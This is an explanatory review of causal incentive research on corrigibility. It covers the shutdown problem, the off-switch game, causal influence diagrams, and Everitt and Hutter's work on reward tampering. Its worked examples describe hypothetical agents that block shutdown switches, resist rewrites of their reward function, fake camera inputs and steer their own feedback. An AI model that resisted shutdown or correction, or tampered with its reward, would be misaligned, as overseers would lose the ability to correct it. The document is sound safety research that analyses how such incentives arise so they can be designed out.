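# What causal incentive research contributed to corrigibility, and where it stalled

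## Before 2019: corrigibility, the shutdown problem and influence diagrams

Causal incentive research is theoretical work on the safety of artificial intelligence. Researchers draw an AI agent, its surroundings and its objective as one diagram of causes and effects, then use it to work out what the agent would gain by controlling. This may include things its designers don't want it to control, such as the feedback that trains it, the opinions of its users, or the person who can switch it off. Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford started the program around 2019.

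Much causal incentive research concerns corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. People have doubted whether the influence diagrams used in this research do more than restate the assumptions drawn into them, and whether many people use them in practice. Both doubts are easier to judge by looking at the corrigibility problem before researchers applied the diagrams to it.

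### What a corrigible agent has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a short workshop paper, introduced the notion of a corrigible agent. On its account, such an agent at least tolerates and preferably assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least to report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or rewrites its own code.

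An ordinary rational agent does none of this by default. The standard model of such an agent is the expected utility maximiser, which has a utility function that gives every outcome a number and takes the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. For almost any utility function, the agent gets more utility by continuing to run with that function unchanged than by letting someone stop or change it. This is true even if the agent has no survival instinct and knows that its programmers meant to give it some other goal, because it rates the change by the goal it has now.

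To study the difficulty in miniature, Soares and colleagues set up what they called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five demands:

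1. If someone presses the button, the function rewards shutting down.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to.
4. It rewards building sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal work.

The fifth demand makes the others hard, since a machine that never does anything would meet the other four. Nayebi (2026), a workshop paper on machine ethics, still defined corrigibility by paraphrasing this list of demands.

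A small example shows the failure. An agent gets a reward of 10 if it runs to the end and 0 if it is stopped. Its overseer will press the off switch with probability 0.3, unless the agent blocks the switch first, which reduces its reward by 1. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it blocks the switch, its reward is 10 − 1 = 9, so it blocks the switch.

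The first theorem in *Corrigibility* covers the general case. Suppose some manipulative action costs the agent *χ* in normal utility and raises the chance of an unpressed button by *δ*. Let *p* be the chance that the button stays unpressed if the agent behaves itself, *v* the value of the manipulative action when nobody presses, and *c* the reward for shutting down on command. The agent prefers to manipulate whenever

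*δ* (*v* − *c*) > *p χ*.

If a blocked press counts as no press, the left side in the example is 0.3 × (9 − 0) = 2.7 and the right side is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The difference of 2 is the gap between 9 and 7. Raising *c* removes the incentive, but raising it too far gives the agent an incentive to get itself shut down, possibly by doing something harmful enough that its programmers press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought that penalizing an agent for deceiving people or tampering with switches was generally unsatisfactory. An agent that still stands to gain from deception has reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They regarded any code that runs such a search as dangerous, even if the search is expected to fail. They remarked that if a toaster design burns the bread, nobody adds a refrigerating element to compete with the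 heating coil. They wanted an agent that had no incentive to deceive in the first place. Everitt and Carey later used diagrams to try to answer the question in this form, as one about incentives rather than restraints.

### The answers on offer by 2018

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sorted the existing proposals under three words: indifference, ignorance and uncertainty.

Indifference methods go back to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later collected the variants. The best known, utility indifference, gives an agent enough utility on shutdown that it is indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down. Soares and colleagues showed that an agent built on their version does shut down on command, but will not give up any utility to ensure that the machines it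 builds can be shut down too. The agent can also gain utility by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed when things go badly for it.

Ignorance means the agent acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) defined this property precisely for agents that learn from reward. They proved that one standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, already has the property, and that another, Sarsa, has it after a simple modification.

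The third idea was to leave the agent unsure of its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a game in which a robot tries to serve a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait so that the human can stop it. A rational human stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

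That argument depends entirely on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she presses at some fixed rate, regardless of whether the action is good, the robot never does better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options. The overseer in the example above presses this way. Her 0.3 chance of pressing gives the agent no information about whether the job is worth doing, so to the agent she is a hazard, like lightning. The example fairly represents an agent that is certain of its goal, but it leaves out the informative human judgement on which the off-switch game relies.

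Carey criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, before he began using influence diagrams. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a game in which the programmers have a 10% chance of writing the robot's reward function with a sign the wrong way round. A robot with the faulty function ignores the instruction to shut down, whatever it has learned about the human's wishes. In 5% of all cases the human loses 50 as a result, an expected loss of 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so the game has negative expected value for her. With trivial changes to the game, the same problem arises from a wrong prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs about what the human wants.

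A flipped sign is a gross error, and Carey's game shows that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. The objection does not depend on the size of the error, though. People want an off switch that works when everything else has gone wrong, and the off-switch theorem holds only if the robot's beliefs about the human are right. Carey instead asked for a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

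### Drawing an agent as a diagram

By this point the literature had several proposals but no shared notation. Soares and colleagues worked with utility functions over three time steps, Orseau and Armstrong with learning algorithms, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with a two-player game. This made it hard to tell whether two proposals removed the same incentive, or did so for the same reason.

Influence diagrams were already available as a candidate notation. Decision analysts had used them since the 1970s to help people make better choices. In these diagrams, chance nodes represent things the agent does not choose directly, decision nodes represent things it chooses, and utility nodes represent the number it tries to maximize on average. Arrows connect the nodes and never form a loop.

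The off-switch example needs four nodes. *Action* is the agent's decision to leave the switch alone or block it. *Press* and *Stopped* are chance nodes for whether the overseer presses the switch and whether the agent stops. *Utility* is the payoff. Arrows run from *Action* and *Press* to *Stopped*, and from *Action* and *Stopped* to *Utility*.

In a causal influence diagram (CID), each arrow into a chance or utility node is a causal link. The conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) gives the test for drawing one: A directly causes B if changing A from outside would change B even with all the other variables held fixed. There is an arrow from action to utility because blocking lowers utility by 1 whether or not the agent would have been stopped. There is no arrow from press to utility because a press affects utility only by stopping the agent.

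Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent observes before it chooses, and is called an information link. The example has none, so the agent must choose without knowing whether the overseer will press the button. If the agent did know, the diagram would have an arrow from press to action, and the agent would block the button only when the overseer was going to press it. Its expected utility would then be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7.

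Every chance node also has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point into it. The decision node has no table, so someone has to supply a policy, a rule that picks an action for each possible observation. The diagram and the policy together determine the probability of every outcome, and hence the expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

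#### Interventions

In an ordinary influence diagram, only the effects of decisions have a definite causal meaning. A causal influence diagram (CID) extends this to every node using Judea Pearl's causal models. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets a variable from outside the model, removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Setting a variable to a value differs from seeing that it has that value. Suppose the agent has left its switch alone. An onlooker who sees that the agent has stopped can conclude that the overseer pressed, so the probability of a press rises from 0.3 to 1. If the onlooker instead stops the agent by pulling the plug, which is do(*stopped* = yes), the probability stays at 0.3.

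#### d-separation

Some conclusions follow from the arrows alone, without any probabilities. The rule for drawing them is d-separation, which concerns the paths between two nodes, followed without regard to the direction of the arrows. If a path passes through a node along a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing the value of the middle node blocks the path. If two arrows meet head to head (A → B ← C), the middle node is called a collider, and the path is blocked unless the value of the collider or of something downstream of it is known. If every path between two nodes is blocked given what is known, the nodes are d-separated, and neither carries any further information about the other.

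In the off-switch graph, every path between action and press runs through a collider, either stopped or utility, so the two are independent when nothing else is known. Observing that the agent is still running, which reveals the value of stopped, makes them dependent. If the agent left the switch alone, the overseer certainly did not press it, but if the agent blocked the switch, the probability that she pressed it is still 0.3.

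Two d-separated nodes are independent in every model that has that graph. Nodes that are not d-separated are dependent in almost all such models, but the graph alone doesn't show whether a particular model is an exception. Influence diagrams already use d-separation: if an observation is d-separated from the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations, the agent can ignore it without losing expected utility, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

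#### What a SCIM adds

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) replaces each table of probabilities with an exact function and puts all the randomness in separate background variables. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the construction in 2002 under another name. In the off-switch example, the background variable is a random number between 0 and 1, and the overseer presses the switch if the number is below 0.3. The agent stops if she presses the switch and it is not blocked. Utility is 10 if the agent runs and 0 if it stops, minus 1 if it blocked the switch. Only the decision is left without a function, and a policy supplies it.

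This makes it possible to answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose the agent left the switch alone and was stopped, and we want to know whether it would have finished the job if it had blocked the switch. We first infer that the background variable must have been below 0.3, then change the action and recompute. The agent would have finished the job and received 9 instead of 0.

Probability tables are not always enough for this. Suppose the overseer can see what the agent does, and experiments show that she presses 30% of the time whichever action it takes. She might ignore the agent and press whenever the random number is below 0.3, or she might press below 0.3 when the agent leaves the switch alone and above 0.7 when it blocks the switch. Now suppose the agent left the switch alone and she pressed. If the agent had blocked the switch instead, she would still have pressed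 under the first function but not under the second, and no experiment can tell the two functions apart. A question that compares outcomes under contradictory interventions, as this one does, is a cross-world query. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) acknowledges the standing criticism that such queries have no answer without assumptions that experiments cannot test, even in principle. A SCIM answers them because whoever wrote its functions has already made those assumptions.

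### The start of the program

The program's first paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, appeared in February 2019. Its stated aim was to provide "a simple and systematic method for inferring agent incentives". Carey recalls in his thesis that he and Everitt spent part of that year at the Future of Humanity Institute discussing Pearl's causal models, which seemed like they might be relevant to problems in AI safety. In late 2020 the two founded what became known as the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to a Future of Humanity Institute announcement, the other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

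In his thesis, Carey says he wanted the approach to provide a more precise and organised way of talking about safety problems, openings for further theory, and definitions that could serve as specifications for designing agents or judging them legally and ethically. He was looking for concepts and proofs, and the thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

Diagrams were particularly attractive because they might make the numbers unnecessary. Nobody knows the real probability that an overseer will press a switch, or how much utility some future machine would lose by blocking it, but people may be able to agree on what affects what. In the off-switch graph, a path leads from action through stopped to utility, which is enough to show that an agent might gain by controlling whether it is stopped. No path leads from action to press, so this agent has nothing to gain by trying to influence its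 overseer's decision, whatever values replace 0.3, 10 and 1. The diagram for an agent that can talk to its overseer would need an arrow from action to press.

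## 2019: Diagrams of reward tampering and of safety proposals

The off-switch graph has only four nodes, so its paths are easy to trace by eye, but larger diagrams need rules. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) provided two rules, one for what an agent would benefit from observing and one for what it would benefit from controlling. Two more papers led by Everitt that year applied the diagrams to agents that interfere with their own reward and to proposals for building safe AI.

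### Incentives to observe and to control

An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if it could get higher expected utility by seeing that variable before it decides. The off-switch agent has one for the overseer's press, because seeing it would let the agent avoid blocking the switch needlessly. Everitt and colleagues proved which diagrams allow such an incentive. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, and, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it must be d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect.

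If a variable passes this test, the agent has a reason to observe it under some choice of probabilities and utilities, though perhaps not under the actual ones. For example, the off-switch graph is the same even if the overseer never presses the switch, but in that case the agent gains nothing by knowing what she will do.

Everitt and colleagues also applied the rule to a question of fairness. Suppose two universities both consider which department an applicant chose, and women apply more often to the competitive departments. One university wants the right number of students in each department and has no reason to know an applicant's gender. The other wants to skew its gender balance and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. The universities use the same data and differ only in their objectives, which a causal influence diagram includes and an ordinary causal graph leaves out.

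An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it would do better by being able to set that variable as well as make its own decision. To find these incentives, one deletes every information link that the agent could ignore without loss, then looks for a directed path from the variable to a utility node. The paper's example is software that recommends how many calories a user should eat, estimating her physical activity from the steps her fitness tracker counts. The software would gain by controlling her activity, which affects her fitness directly. It would also gain by improving the tracker's firmware, but only because better step counts lead to better recommendations. It would gain nothing by improving an estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count.

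For corrigibility, it is good if an agent has reason to make its overseer's feedback more informative, but dangerous if it has reason to control what the feedback will be.

This definition does not depend on what the agent can do. The off-switch agent has an intervention incentive on the press because it would get 10 instead of 9 if it could ensure that the overseer never pressed, but no path leads from its action to the press. To remedy this, Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), called an incentive actionable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to its utility. They called an actionable incentive for control, as opposed to information, a tampering incentive. Later papers use the term instrumental control incentive for much the same idea.

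*Understanding Agent Incentives* proves its results for diagrams with a single decision and leaves diagrams with several decisions or agents to a second part. The tampering diagrams have several decisions, so Everitt and Hutter reached their conclusions about them by tracing paths with the same reasoning, without a theorem for such diagrams.

### The reward function as part of the world

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total reward, a number it receives at each step. Everitt and Hutter studied agents that raise this number without doing the task. They set aside reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the function. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent scored more by circling past the same targets than by trying to win the boat race. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces the reward, which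 may mean changing the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its inputs. A revised version in *Synthese*, by Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna (2021), counted feedback tampering as a case of reward function tampering, which left two forms, reward function tampering and input tampering.

In the 2019 paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. The diagram has a state, an action and a reward for each time step. The first state and the first action affect the second state, and each state affects the reward at that step. The agent observes the state before it acts. Every path from an action to a later reward runs through a later state, so the agent can earn reward only by moving things around, as its designers intended.

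On a real machine, a program computes the reward, and the agent may be able to reach that program. In the grid, two special squares hold the signs for diamonds and rocks, and the agent flips a sign by standing on its square. To draw this, Everitt and Hutter added a node for the reward function at each step. It affects the reward at that step and the reward function at the next step, which the agent's action also affects. Two routes now lead from the first action to the second reward:

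- action 1 → state 2 → reward 2
- action 1 → reward function 2 → reward 2

The lower route is the tampering route. The agent gets the most reward by flipping the sign for rocks and then filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter did not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to prevent tampering indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Like Soares and colleagues, they wanted an agent with no incentive to tamper.

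### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite its own code should judge simulated futures by its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter called this current-RF (reward function) optimization. An ordinary agent at time *t* expects a later state *S*ₖ to earn *R*(*S*ₖ; *Θ*ₖ), where *Θ*ₖ is the reward function at that later time. A current-RF agent scores the same state as *R*(*S*ₖ; *Θ*ₜ). In the diagram, an arrow from reward function 1 to reward 2 replaces the arrow from reward function 2. The agent cannot change reward function 1 because it was in place before the first action.

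The agent must be able to apply the reward function to states it has never visited, which is easy enough if the function is a program it can call. Learning a model that predicts its reward is not enough. If such an agent stepped on the special squares by accident a few times, it would learn that tampering increases its reward and would plan to do it again.

One path through the reward function remains:

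action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward 3

The agent scores state 3 with its current reward function, but state 3 depends partly on its next action, which it will choose to serve whatever reward function it has by then. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its current reward function.

Suppose an agent can deliver ten diamonds in a run, five in each half, and its reward function gives a reward of 1 for each. There is a 0.3 chance that its designer will rewrite the function at half-time to reward something else, after which the agent would deliver no more diamonds. The agent can block the rewrite, but it would then deliver only nine diamonds. If it plans for the possible rewrite, it expects to deliver 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 diamonds without blocking and 9 with blocking, so it blocks the rewrite. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it expects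 10 without blocking and 9 with blocking, so it leaves the designer alone.

Everitt and Hutter named the two designs after time inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with a changing goal to undo its own earlier work. An agent that plans for the change is TI-aware, and one that ignores it is TI-unaware. The TI-unaware agent needs two diagrams, one showing what will happen and one showing what the agent assumes will happen. In the second diagram, the agent's next action will serve its present reward function, however that function changes. Reward function 2 therefore gives no useful information for action 2, so the link between them can be removed, which also removes the path to reward 3.

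The TI-unaware agent has a false model of its own future, so it does not resist correction. Everitt and Hutter warned that designers may have to keep such an agent from accidentally learning the true model. Following Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption, they suggested that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-unaware agents, while Sarsa may produce TI-aware ones.

#### What this buys in corrigibility

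Everitt and Hutter divided corrigibility into two grades. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent its user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to do so, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user may later object to. They left out *Corrigibility*'s requirement that the agent not manipulate or deceive, because they regarded deceit as a kind of reward tampering. They considered only corrections to the agent's objective, so their analysis covers a shutdown command only if it is a new reward function that rewards stopping.

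On this scale the TI-aware agent is not even weakly corrigible, though it does protect its reward function from accidents and hostile outsiders. The TI-unaware agent is weakly corrigible, but often no more than that. It will walk across the special squares if they lie on the shortest route, even though crossing them reverses its goal, and it has no reason to repair the channel through which its user corrects it.

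Everitt and Hutter gave the example of an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function once the agent has made that many. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function gives reward for diamonds without limit. By the time the user corrects the agent, neither of them can stop the process. Soares and colleagues had found a similar problem with utility indifference.

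Designers could try to discourage tampering through the reward function, for instance by penalizing the agent for stepping on the special squares. Everitt and Hutter left open whether this would work reliably in a complicated environment.

Even weak corrigibility depends on Everitt and Hutter's assumption that the reward function does not affect the state of the world directly, so the diagram has no arrow from one to the other. The assumption fails if other agents can read the function and act on it, for instance when deciding whether to make a contract with the agent that has it. It would also fail if an overseer inspected an agent's goals before letting it run. An agent that knew this would have a reason to change its reward function, whether or not it foresaw the effect on its own later behaviour. The theory can be used to show that an agent has no tampering incentive in a given diagram,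 but someone must first establish that the diagram has the right arrows.

### Feedback that the agent can influence

Few real tasks come with a good reward function. In online reward modelling, the user gives feedback while the agent works, and a reward model turns the feedback into a reward function. This lets the user correct an agent that games its reward, but it also adds a causal path from the agent's action to the state, then to the user's feedback, and then to the reward. For example, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds might ask its user a leading question to which most people would answer "rocks".

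In the grid version, diamonds and rocks are each randomly worth 1 or −1 to the user, and the agent does not know which. It can ask an expert, who gives the true values, or a fool, who says that both are worth 1. Suppose the agent can deliver one diamond and one rock. If it asks the expert, it delivers only the items worth 1 and expects a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is also what the user gets on average. If it asks the fool, it delivers both and collects a reward of 2, so a standard agent asks the fool, even though the user then gets 0 on average.

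Judging the future by the current reward function gives mixed results here. A TI-aware agent has an incentive to keep its reward function unchanged, so it avoids feedback. Everitt and Hutter describe a variant in which the expert and the fool both chase the agent. The agent runs from both, but if the expert catches it, it then runs only from the fool. A TI-unaware agent neither avoids nor seeks feedback, and wanders until it happens to meet one of the two. In this grid it is more likely to meet the expert, so it usually ends up with the right goal, but it has no incentive to learn what its user wants.

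#### Uninfluenceable reward learning

To give the agent a reason to learn, designers can make its reward depend directly on the user's true preferences, which the agent never observes. CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, has this structure. An arrow from the user's preferences to reward replaces the arrow from feedback to reward, so feedback is now only evidence about something the agent cannot change. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, cannot plan to push those beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of the beliefs it might hold after asking for feedback equals its current belief.

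In the example, the fool gives the same answer whatever the truth is, so the agent learns nothing from him. Delivering both items is then worth 0 on average, while asking the expert is still worth 1. The agent therefore asks the expert and has reason to keep him available. Its goal also stays the same over time, which may discourage it from starting things it could not reverse once it knew more.

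These advantages depend on the agent knowing how feedback arises from the user's preferences and the state of the world, including states in which the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent never observes the preferences, so it cannot learn this from data, and the designers must specify it. If they wrongly treat the expert and the fool as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers. Carey's game with the wrong prior had shown the same weakness in CIRL. Everitt and Hutter proposed making the agent TI-unaware about this one part of its design, so that it would not resist the designers correcting that part. If the designers cannot make such corrections, they wrote, the agent may fail to be even weakly corrigible.

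Armstrong, who had worked on the same problem, compared his formalism with Everitt and Hutter's in an online post. A commenter proposed a way to separate two easily confused properties. A process is uninfluenceable if the feedback has no effect on the reward in any individual case, while Armstrong's condition against "rigging" requires only that the effect be zero on average. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether its reward function will favour rocks or diamonds influences the outcome without shifting the average.

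#### Feedback from a run that never happened

Another way to cut the path is to base the reward on the feedback the user would have given had the agent followed a policy known to be safe. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where the agent can meet only the expert. An agent that has already met both can work out what it would have heard there, and it judges its plans by that feedback. This is an early example of a path-specific objective, which ignores the agent's effects along a chosen causal path.

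Everitt and Hutter thought this method less sensitive to some mistakes in the designers' account of feedback, because the reward model only has to interpret answers from a run without tampering. The agent still needs a counterfactual model good enough to predict those answers. The agent also scores real states by the feedback from an imaginary run, so its objective is a cross-world query.

### False inputs and the agent's beliefs

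An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In the last version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows the agent's square and the eight around it. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to the picture. In the diagram, the path runs from the action to the camera, the image, and then the reward. Similarly, outside grids, an agent being trained to grab an object learned to place its hand where it only looked to a human judge as though it was holding the object.

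In principle, judging the future by the camera's current setting would remove the agent's incentive to tamper with the camera. Designers can usually give the agent their reward program, but the relation between the world and an image of it is complicated and mostly outside their control. Everitt and Hutter therefore turned to Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal of model-based utility functions, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. The image then serves only as evidence about that state, so covering the lens would leave the agent with worse evidence.

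The agent must score plans by its current beliefs about future states. If it used the beliefs it would hold later, it could gain by deceiving its future self. Designers must also find the concept of an actual diamond, as distinct from a picture of one, in the agent's internal model, which may change as the agent learns.

The result also depends on what counts as the agent. Researchers often find that a planner exploits errors in a learned world model, choosing a plan that has high predicted reward but fails in practice. Everitt and Hutter replied that they treat the planner and the world model together as one agent, which has no incentive to tamper with its own beliefs. If only the planner counts as the agent, the world model is part of its environment, and the planner may well have an incentive to exploit it.

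### One pattern and its price

Everitt and Hutter claimed that each tampering problem corresponds to a causal path and each solution to a change in the diagram that removes that path. Every solution changes what the agent uses to score its plans, replacing something it can influence with something it cannot. The replacement may be something the agent already has, such as its current reward function or current beliefs. It may also be a latent variable, which nobody observes directly, such as the user's true preferences or her feedback in an imaginary run.

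Designers can easily supply a current reward function, but an agent that judges everything by it has no reason to find out whether it is right. An agent that serves a latent variable has a reason to learn, but its designers must tell it how to infer the variable, and if they get this wrong, it may become confident in the wrong answer. Everitt and Hutter suggested combining several designs in one system, where the designs vote on plans or can veto one another. They left it to later work to turn the principles into practical learning algorithms and check that these work where tampering is possible.

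### Safety proposals as diagrams

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used the notation to compare frameworks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can exceed human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. A framework here is a way of building or training a system, or of placing it in an environment, rather than a particular algorithm. The paper included diagrams for ordinary reinforcement learning, current-RF optimization, reward modelling and CIRL, and then for a group of question-answering systems.

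The clearest result is a comparison of reward modelling and CIRL, both of which make an agent learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the user's preferences affect the reward only through her feedback, whereas in CIRL they affect it directly. In CIRL, the human's actions change the world as well as informing the agent. The CIRL agent never sees its reward, and may not know how well it has done even at the end.

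The question-answering diagrams show a different danger. Suppose a system is rewarded for correctly predicting whether a company will fail, and investors read its predictions. A path leads from its answer through the state of the world to its reward, so the system can gain by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2017 Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle to prevent this. After someone submits a question, a biased coin toss determines whether people read the answer. If they do, the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. If nobody reads it, the system is rewarded for accuracy. The system therefore has no incentive to influence people through the answers they read.

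Everitt and colleagues also drew diagrams of debate and of iterated distillation and amplification. In debate, two systems argue before a user, whose judgement decides which of them gets the reward. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person combines a weaker system's answers to easy questions to train a stronger system on a hard one. They admitted that comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's picture of many narrow systems working together, did not fit the diagrams well. Each service can be an agent in the diagram, but the whole collection does not naturally count as one.

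The 2019 work acknowledged that these diagrams depend heavily on the choices of the person drawing them. An accurate diagram has a directed path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could change the second, but the person drawing it still chooses which variables to include and whether to split one into several. The diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't show the reward function separately from the state, so it doesn't show the tampering route. That route appears only when the reward function has its own node.

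### Formal analysis or a way of communicating

When Everitt and colleagues asked for comments on this paper online, one reader doubted that such diagrams were of much use. He wrote that each box stands for a complicated function, and that we usually learn far more about an AI system from what is inside the boxes than from how they connect. People can also divide a system into boxes in different ways, so two diagrams may not be comparable, and he thought the diagrams for CIRL and for iterated distillation and amplification were not. He suggested that readers who need the written description to understand a diagram should perhaps use the description instead.

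A co-author agreed that choosing how much to put in each node was a matter of judgement, and said most of the diagrams had gone through several versions. He thought the two frameworks were hard to compare because CIRL is a broad idea and the other is a fairly detailed training method, and that drawing them made this clear. He pointed out that causal influence diagrams have exact meanings, whereas he had found no such definition for diagrams of information flow. The reader accepted these points but asked whether the paper was still using its diagrams communicatively or metaphorically.

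Another reader argued that the counterfactual oracle removes the incentive only if the machinery that checks the unread answers measures the right thing and the system cannot manipulate that machinery. He also objected to the paper's claim that a trained agent keeps acting as if it were maximizing its training reward, because training often produces an agent that pursues something else. The author conceded the first point and said that they should probably weaken the claim about trained agents.

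That second concession affects all three papers, because each derives an agent's incentives from the objective in the diagram. If training leaves the agent with a different objective, the diagram does not describe that agent. The view that the diagrams are only a way of communicating fits the frameworks paper fairly well. It proves no theorems, and its most formal step is to apply the intervention criterion to the question-answering system. The tampering analysis relies more on the formal rules, because Everitt and Hutter use d-separation to justify deleting the link that distinguishes an agent that resists a new objective from one that accepts it.

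## 2020–2021: Exact definitions of incentives, and the charge that they restate assumptions

The 2019 definition of an intervention incentive included variables that an agent would like to control but could not influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argued that this overstated what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under the older definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program cannot cause it, and a pilot has an observation incentive for her altitude even if her sensors are broken beyond repair. The paper proposed a control incentive, for variables that an agent would use its decision to control, and a response incentive, for variables that affect the decision under every optimal policy.

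*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) merged this work with the 2019 paper. It kept the 2019 concepts but called them value of information and value of control, as decision analysts do. It also kept the response incentive and renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive. According to Carey's 2024 thesis, most later work on incentives and AI safety builds on *Agent Incentives*.

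### Four questions about one variable

The definitions apply to a SCIM with a single decision. *D* is the decision, *π* is the agent's policy, *U* is the agent's total utility, E[*U*] is its average, and *X* is the variable in question. In the off-switch example, the overseer presses the switch with probability 0.3, and the agent's expected utility is 7 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it blocks the switch.

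#### Value of information

Value of information is the 2019 observation incentive under its older name. To test for it, one compares the best the agent can do with and without an information link from *X* to *D*:

max over *π* of E[*U*] without the link < max over *π* of E[*U*] with the link.

The off-switch agent's best expected utility rises from 9 to 9.7 if it can see whether the overseer will press, so *press* has a value of information of 0.7. The test does not apply to *stopped*, because a link from *stopped* to the decision would form a loop.

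#### Response incentive

An observation that is worth having also affects what the agent does. The response incentive concerns this effect, and it extends to variables that reach the agent only indirectly. A policy responds to *X* if, for some value *x* and some setting *ε* of the background variables,

*D*(*ε*; do(*X* = *x*)) ≠ *D*(*ε*).

The left side is the decision the same policy would produce if someone set *X* to *x* from outside. *X* has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

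The off-switch agent observes nothing, so it can't respond to anything. If it can observe in advance whether the overseer will press the switch, its only optimal policy is to block the switch when she will press it and leave it alone otherwise, so *press* has a response incentive. If she presses exactly when she notices a fault, the fault has a response incentive too, even though the agent never observes it.

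A variable can have a response incentive without value of information, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school applicants attend, which affects their education and, in turn, their grades. Race has a response incentive because it affects the prediction through the school. It has no value of information because adding it would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. If the university hides the school from the model, race gains value of information and loses its response incentive.

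Under counterfactual fairness, a 2017 definition, a decision is unfair if changing a person's sensitive attribute would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

#### Value of control

Value of control is likewise the 2019 intervention incentive, now with a formula:

max over *π* of E[*U*] < max over *π* and *g* of E[*U* with *X* set by *g*].

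Here *g* is any new function for *X* with the same inputs as the old one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* quotes an older description of value of control as the most a decision maker should pay a wizard to control the variable. The off-switch agent would pay up to 1 to keep the overseer from pressing, because it would then expect 10 instead of 9.

The definition lets the agent choose a function as well as a fixed value, because some variables, such as the step count in the 2019 fitness example, matter only for the information they carry.

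#### Instrumental control incentive

The instrumental control incentive adds the requirement that the agent can influence the variable, by means of a two-step counterfactual. Let *X*(*d*) be the value that *X* would have taken if the decision had been *d*. Let *U*(*X*(*d*)) be the utility if *X* takes that value while the agent's actual decision, and everything else it affects, stays as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X*, given the agent's observations *o*, if under every optimal policy some decision *d* makes

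E[*U*(*X*(*d*)) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*].

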